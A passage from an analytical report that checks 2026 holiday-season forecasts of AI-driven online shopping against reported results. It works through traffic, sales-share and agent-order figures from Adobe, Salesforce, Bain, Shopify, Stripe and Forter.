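| Visits from AI services | Adobe, Shopify | Shoppers who take AI's advice but open the store themselves |
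| Sales that AI "influenced" | Salesforce | Whether AI made any difference to the purchase |
| Orders that agents placed | Stripe, Forter | Agents on other companies' systems, and agents that go unrecognized |

### What the forecasters expected

Adobe expected AI traffic to double over the holidays (Vartabedian, 2026, *Consumer AI use a boon for the holidays as AI traffic doubles*).

Salesforce made a much bolder-sounding forecast, that 20 percent of all holiday e-commerce traffic would come from "AI chat agents." But Salesforce's *2026 Holiday Predictions* (2026) explains that this includes autonomous agents doing background tasks and software that retailers use to copy competitors' prices. Such software can add a lot of traffic without buying anything. Salesforce's *Shopping Insights HQ* repeats the 20 percent figure without mentioning the price-checking software, so a reader could easily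 take it for a forecast about shoppers.

Salesforce's data may already show the effect of such software. Worldwide traffic to online stores grew 18 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while orders rose 1 percent. However, people browsing more without buying much more would produce the same pattern.

Bain forecast total US holiday sales of $1,016 billion, up 4.5 percent and above $1 trillion for the first time, but did not estimate AI's share. It expected non-store sales, which are mostly online, to rise 9 percent to about $321 billion, and sales in stores to rise 2.5 percent to about $695 billion. Non-store sales would therefore make up less than a third of the total but about 60 percent of the growth. People moving their shopping online could explain this even if AI contributed nothing.

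### Thanksgiving to Cyber Monday

Online spending beat expectations. Americans spent $48.6 billion online from 26 to 30 November, 9.9 percent more than in 2025, according to Adobe. They spent $15.6 billion on Cyber Monday, more than the $15.1 billion forecast. Adobe attributed the especially strong growth on Thanksgiving and Black Friday to early, competitive deals.

| Forecast | What had happened by early December |
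|---|---|
| Adobe: Cyber Monday spending up 6.2% | Up 9.5% |
| Adobe: AI traffic would double | Up 91% on Cyber Monday |
| Salesforce: AI chat agents would bring 20% of holiday traffic | Unclear |
| Bain: non-store sales up 9% | Online spending up 9.9% over the five days, by Adobe's count |
| Bain: total holiday sales above $1 trillion | Not known until after the season |

Adobe's forecast for AI traffic was close to the Cyber Monday result, but that is only one day. Bain's forecast also looks reasonable so far, but the five days cover only part of the season, and heavy discounts may have moved some purchases forward from December.

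The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026), which appears to carry Salesforce's results, reported that one in five shoppers started their Cyber Week shopping with AI. This is similar to the 20 percent forecast but doesn't confirm it, because the forecast covered visits, including those by software, rather than shoppers. For example, someone who starts with ChatGPT and then types in the stores' addresses counts as a shopper who started with AI, but their visits to those stores don't count as AI traffic.

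### Growth slowed, but the number of extra visits didn't

The 91 percent increase looks like a sharp slowdown. AI traffic on Black Friday 2025 rose 805 percent from a year earlier, according to Adobe data cited in Restaurant Business' *On Black Friday, a glimpse at how AI shopping might impact restaurants*.

Adobe also reported that AI traffic on Cyber Monday 2026 was up 1,373 percent over two years, so it was 14.73 times the 2024 level. Dividing that by this year's growth gives the 2025 level:

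14.73 ÷ 1.91 = 7.7

For every 100 visits from AI on Cyber Monday 2024, there were about 770 in 2025 and 1,470 in 2026. The increase was similar in both years, about 670 visits and then 700, but the growth rate fell from about 670 percent to 91 percent because the second year started from a larger number.

Other companies' figures for growth in AI traffic varied widely. Salesforce reported 104 percent, close to Adobe's figure. The marketing platform Yotpo reported more than 750 percent for 2026, according to *Shopify records 24 percent increase in Black Friday Cyber Monday sales* (Cole, 2026). A huge percentage increase can still mean few visits if a company's customers had very little AI traffic in 2025.

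### AI's share of sales

Bain found in spring 2026 that AI supplied up to a quarter of referral traffic for some retailers, but less than 1 percent of all traffic. Growth rates don't show AI's share of the total.

Both figures can be true because most people don't reach a store through a referral link on another site. They open the store's app, type its address or come from a search engine or an email. If a store gets a million visits, including 30,000 through referral links, and 7,500 of those referrals come from AI, then AI accounts for a quarter of the referrals but 0.75 percent of all visits.

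Visits from AI are worth more than others, however. On Cyber Monday each one earned 103 percent more revenue than a visit from elsewhere, according to Adobe. If *t* is AI's share of visits and *r* is the revenue from an AI visit divided by the revenue from any other visit, then:

AI's share of sales = *tr* ÷ (1 − *t* + *tr*)

"103 percent more" means that *r* is 2.03. Suppose a store gets 1,000 visits, 10 of them from AI, so *t* is 1 percent. If the other 990 visits bring in $1 each, they total $990. The 10 AI visits bring in $2.03 each, or $20.30. AI's share of sales is $20.30 out of $1,010.30, or 2.0 percent.

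The next table applies the formula to all $15.6 billion of Cyber Monday spending.

| AI's share of visits | AI's share of sales | Sales on Cyber Monday |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0% | About $160 million |
| 1% | 2.0% | About $310 million |
| 2% | 4.0% | About $620 million |
| 20% | 33.7% | About $5.3 billion |

AI's true share of visits was probably below 2 percent. Bain's figure was under 1 percent in the spring, and the AI traffic Adobe measured took a year to nearly double. If all the traffic in Salesforce's forecast were shoppers clicking on links, AI would have brought in a third of Cyber Monday's online sales (last row), which is hard to believe.

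The formula also shows that AI's share of sales can stay small even after fast growth. If AI brought 0.5 percent of visits on Cyber Monday 2025, when each AI visit earned 35 percent more than other visits, its share of sales would have been 0.7 percent. If AI visits then grew 91 percent while other visits stayed level, AI would have brought 0.95 percent of visits in 2026. At the new *r* of 2.03, its share of sales would have nearly tripled, to 1.9 percent.

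### Why "influenced" sales are so much larger

Salesforce estimated AI's share at about ten times that level. It expected AI to influence 21 percent of a forecast $357 billion in worldwide online sales from 24 to 30 November, according to TMTPost's *赛富时预计2026年网络星期全球线上销售额达3570亿美元，AI及智能体将影响758亿美元销售* (2026). For Black Friday 2025, Salesforce had put AI-influenced sales at $14.2 billion worldwide and $3 billion in the US, according to Slashdot's *AI Helps Drive Record $11.8B in Black Friday Online Spending*. The US figure is about a quarter of the $11.8 billion that Adobe counted that day, although the two companies measure sales differently.

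Chatbots seem to account for little of the AI-influenced sales, judging by growth rates. Salesforce expected influenced sales to rise 13 percent while all online sales rose 6 percent, which would raise AI's share only from about 20 to 21 percent. Over the same year, AI traffic roughly doubled. If chatbot sales had also doubled and other influenced sales hadn't shrunk, chatbots could have supplied at most about an eighth of influenced sales in 2025. Retailers' own recommendation tools, which many stores had long before ChatGPT, probably supplied much of the rest.

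### Why visitors from AI buy more often

On Cyber Monday, visits from AI were 72 percent more likely to end in a purchase than other visits, up from 17 percent in 2025. People who choose to use AI may differ from other shoppers, so the comparison can't show that AI brought retailers more revenue, which is how Adobe presents it.

One likely difference is that shoppers who used AI planned to spend more. People who used AI for all or most of their Black Friday purchases expected to spend 46 percent more than average, according to PYMNTS's *Black Friday's Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026). Someone with $1,500 for a new TV has more reason to ask ChatGPT for advice than someone replacing a phone charger, and would probably have bought a TV without the advice.

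AI can also raise the purchase rate just by reducing the number of visits. Suppose one shopper looks at lamps on a store's website on four different days and buys an $80 lamp on the last. Another compares the same lamps in ChatGPT, then visits the store's website once and buys the same one. The store sells one $80 lamp to each shopper, but its sales per visit are $20 for the first and $80 for the second.

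Yagmur Ilgen, creative director at the digital agency Baunfire, made a similar point in DesignRush's *Black Friday Deals Change Direction in 2025 as AI Tools Outperform Discounts* (2025), arguing that shoppers from AI tools arrive "already closer to a decision." Adobe's data are only partly consistent with this. Visitors from AI spent 94 percent more time on the site and viewed 47 percent more pages, though people who have already decided would be expected to browse less. Some of the difference arises because fewer of them left immediately, and very short visits lower the average.

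Shoppers who came from AI also spent more per order. Their visits were worth 2.03 times as much but led to a purchase only 1.72 times as often, so their average order must have been about 18 percent larger (2.03 ÷ 1.72 = 1.18). AI may have persuaded people to buy better products, or people may have used it mostly to shop for expensive ones.

*AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026) reports that AI visitors' lead in purchase rates was even larger in September, at 90 percent. The lead may have narrowed by Cyber Monday because nearly everyone who visits a store that day is thinking of buying something.

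AI probably causes some purchases. It can lead someone to a small shop they had never heard of, or answer a question that was keeping them from buying. An AI company could measure this by showing store links to a random half of its users and comparing what the two halves bought across all stores.

Salesforce's comparison of retailers has the same weakness, because retailers that can afford an AI shopping agent may also have better websites and larger advertising budgets. Salesforce reported that sales in the 2025 season grew 6.2 percent at retailers with their own agents and 3.9 percent at those without. That is 59 percent higher growth, as Salesforce described it, but a difference of only 2.3 percentage points. The Agile Brand Guide gave a similar figure of 69 percent for Cyber Week 2026.

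### Shopify's 6.6 times

Shopify's merchants sold just over $18 billion of goods worldwide from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, 24 percent more than in 2025. Reports differ on how much shopping through AI grew. Cole wrote that shopping through agents rose 6.6 percent, but Media Innovation's *ShopifyのBFCM世界売上高が前年比24％増の181億ドル AI経由注文は6.6倍に* (2026) reported that orders through AI were 6.6 times as high as a year earlier.

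The correct figure is much more likely to be 6.6 times than 6.6 percent. *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in the third quarter, orders through AI were 3.3 times the 2025 level and AI traffic was 2.6 times. Growth of 6.6 percent would have been a sharp slowdown, which Shopify would have been very unlikely to advertise. Cole's figure of 5.8 percent for growth in visits from AI may also be a mistake for 5.8 times.

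The 6.6-fold growth in AI orders isn't enough to work out how many there were. If Shopify's total orders grew about as fast as its sales, AI's share of them rose roughly fivefold (6.6 ÷ 1.24 = 5.3), which could mean from 0.1 to 0.5 percent or from 1 to 5 percent. Rijo (2026), in *Shopify revenue gains 32% to $3.7bn as AI-referred orders rise 3.3x*, called the third-quarter AI orders "still a trickle" compared with the $119.1 billion that merchants sold in those three months.

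Most of these orders probably came from people who followed a link and checked out themselves. Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, said separately on Black Friday morning that sales through AI agents in Shop, the company's shopping app, had risen to 3.3 times the 2025 level. He also said agents were playing "a real role" on Black Friday for the first time. Ehsan pointed out that Shopify gave no dollar figure for these agent sales.

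### Orders that agents placed

*AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents from Black Friday to Cyber Monday. That is about 0.05 percent of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same days in 2025. Shopify's merchants were taking about $2.3 million a minute on Black Friday morning, enough to reach $20 million in less than nine minutes.

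Brian Stempeck, a cofounder of Evertune, which tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth "definitely disappointing." Stripe's head of economic research, Ernie Tedeschi, replied that the technology was three months old and that people who had tried it seemed to be coming back. Muse, the main agent that could shop without a paid subscription, had launched only in September.

Stripe's count is a minimum for the whole market, because agents can also pay through other companies. According to Ehsan, Bain has estimated that agents make 0.4 percent of the world's online purchases, or 0.2 percent by value. If that 0.2 percent share had held in the US from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, agents would have bought about $83 million of goods, four times what Stripe counted.

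Forter reported the largest growth. It said agents placed 197 times as many orders on its network from 26 to 30 November as in the 2025 peak season. It did not give the number of orders, so agents' share could still be very small. If they placed one order in a million in 2025, they would now place fewer than 200 in a million. Forter also sells fraud protection to retailers, so it benefits if they think agents are becoming important.

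Forter's figures are more useful for comparing agents with one another. Muse placed 53 percent of agents' orders in the week to 29 November, followed by xAI's Grok with 19 percent and ChatGPT with 18 percent. Agents' orders averaged $218, compared with $98 for orders people placed directly. Bain's estimate instead implies that a typical purchase by an agent is worth half as much as other online purchases. Travel may explain some of the difference, because agents' travel orders on Forter's network averaged $509.

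Muse also changed how agents paid. In the week of 7 September, agents placed 15 percent of their orders through stores' own web pages and the rest through protocols such as UCP. By late November, they placed 80 percent through stores' own pages. Orders through protocols still almost quadrupled, because the total number of agents' orders grew 16-fold over roughly the same period.

### ChatGPT Wallet, Google's checkout and Walmart's profiles

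None of these results includes purchase counts for ChatGPT Wallet, Google's checkout or Walmart's Agent Profiles, so it is unclear how many people used them, though Forter's data give some indication.

The share is clearest for Google, whose checkout produced 2 percent of agents' orders on Forter's network in the week to 29 November. Its orders averaged $116 over the autumn. Shoppers normally press "Pay with GPay" themselves, so most of these orders were probably in-chat checkouts rather than purchases an agent made alone. The network covers only Forter's customers, who may not include many of the stores that joined Google's checkout.

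Forter doesn't list OpenAI's dots, the agents that use the Wallet. It attributes 2 percent of orders to ChatGPT Agent, and may have included some orders from dots in that figure, since both shop on stores' own pages. Only Pro subscribers could use the Wallet that weekend, so a small number of orders from dots wouldn't be surprising.

The 18 percent for ChatGPT itself is harder to explain. Forter classes these orders as coming through the Agentic Commerce Protocol, although OpenAI had withdrawn Instant Checkout in March. Some stores may have kept taking orders through the protocol, or Forter may be counting purchases that people finished at a store's checkout inside the ChatGPT app. Either way, the orders don't look like Wallet purchases, because the Wallet pays through a store's ordinary checkout.

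Muse's 53 percent doesn't show how many people used Walmart's Agent Profiles either. Forter says Muse fills in stores' own pages, while Agent Profiles work through Walmart's separate Gateway. The profiles had also been available for only four days when Black Friday began.
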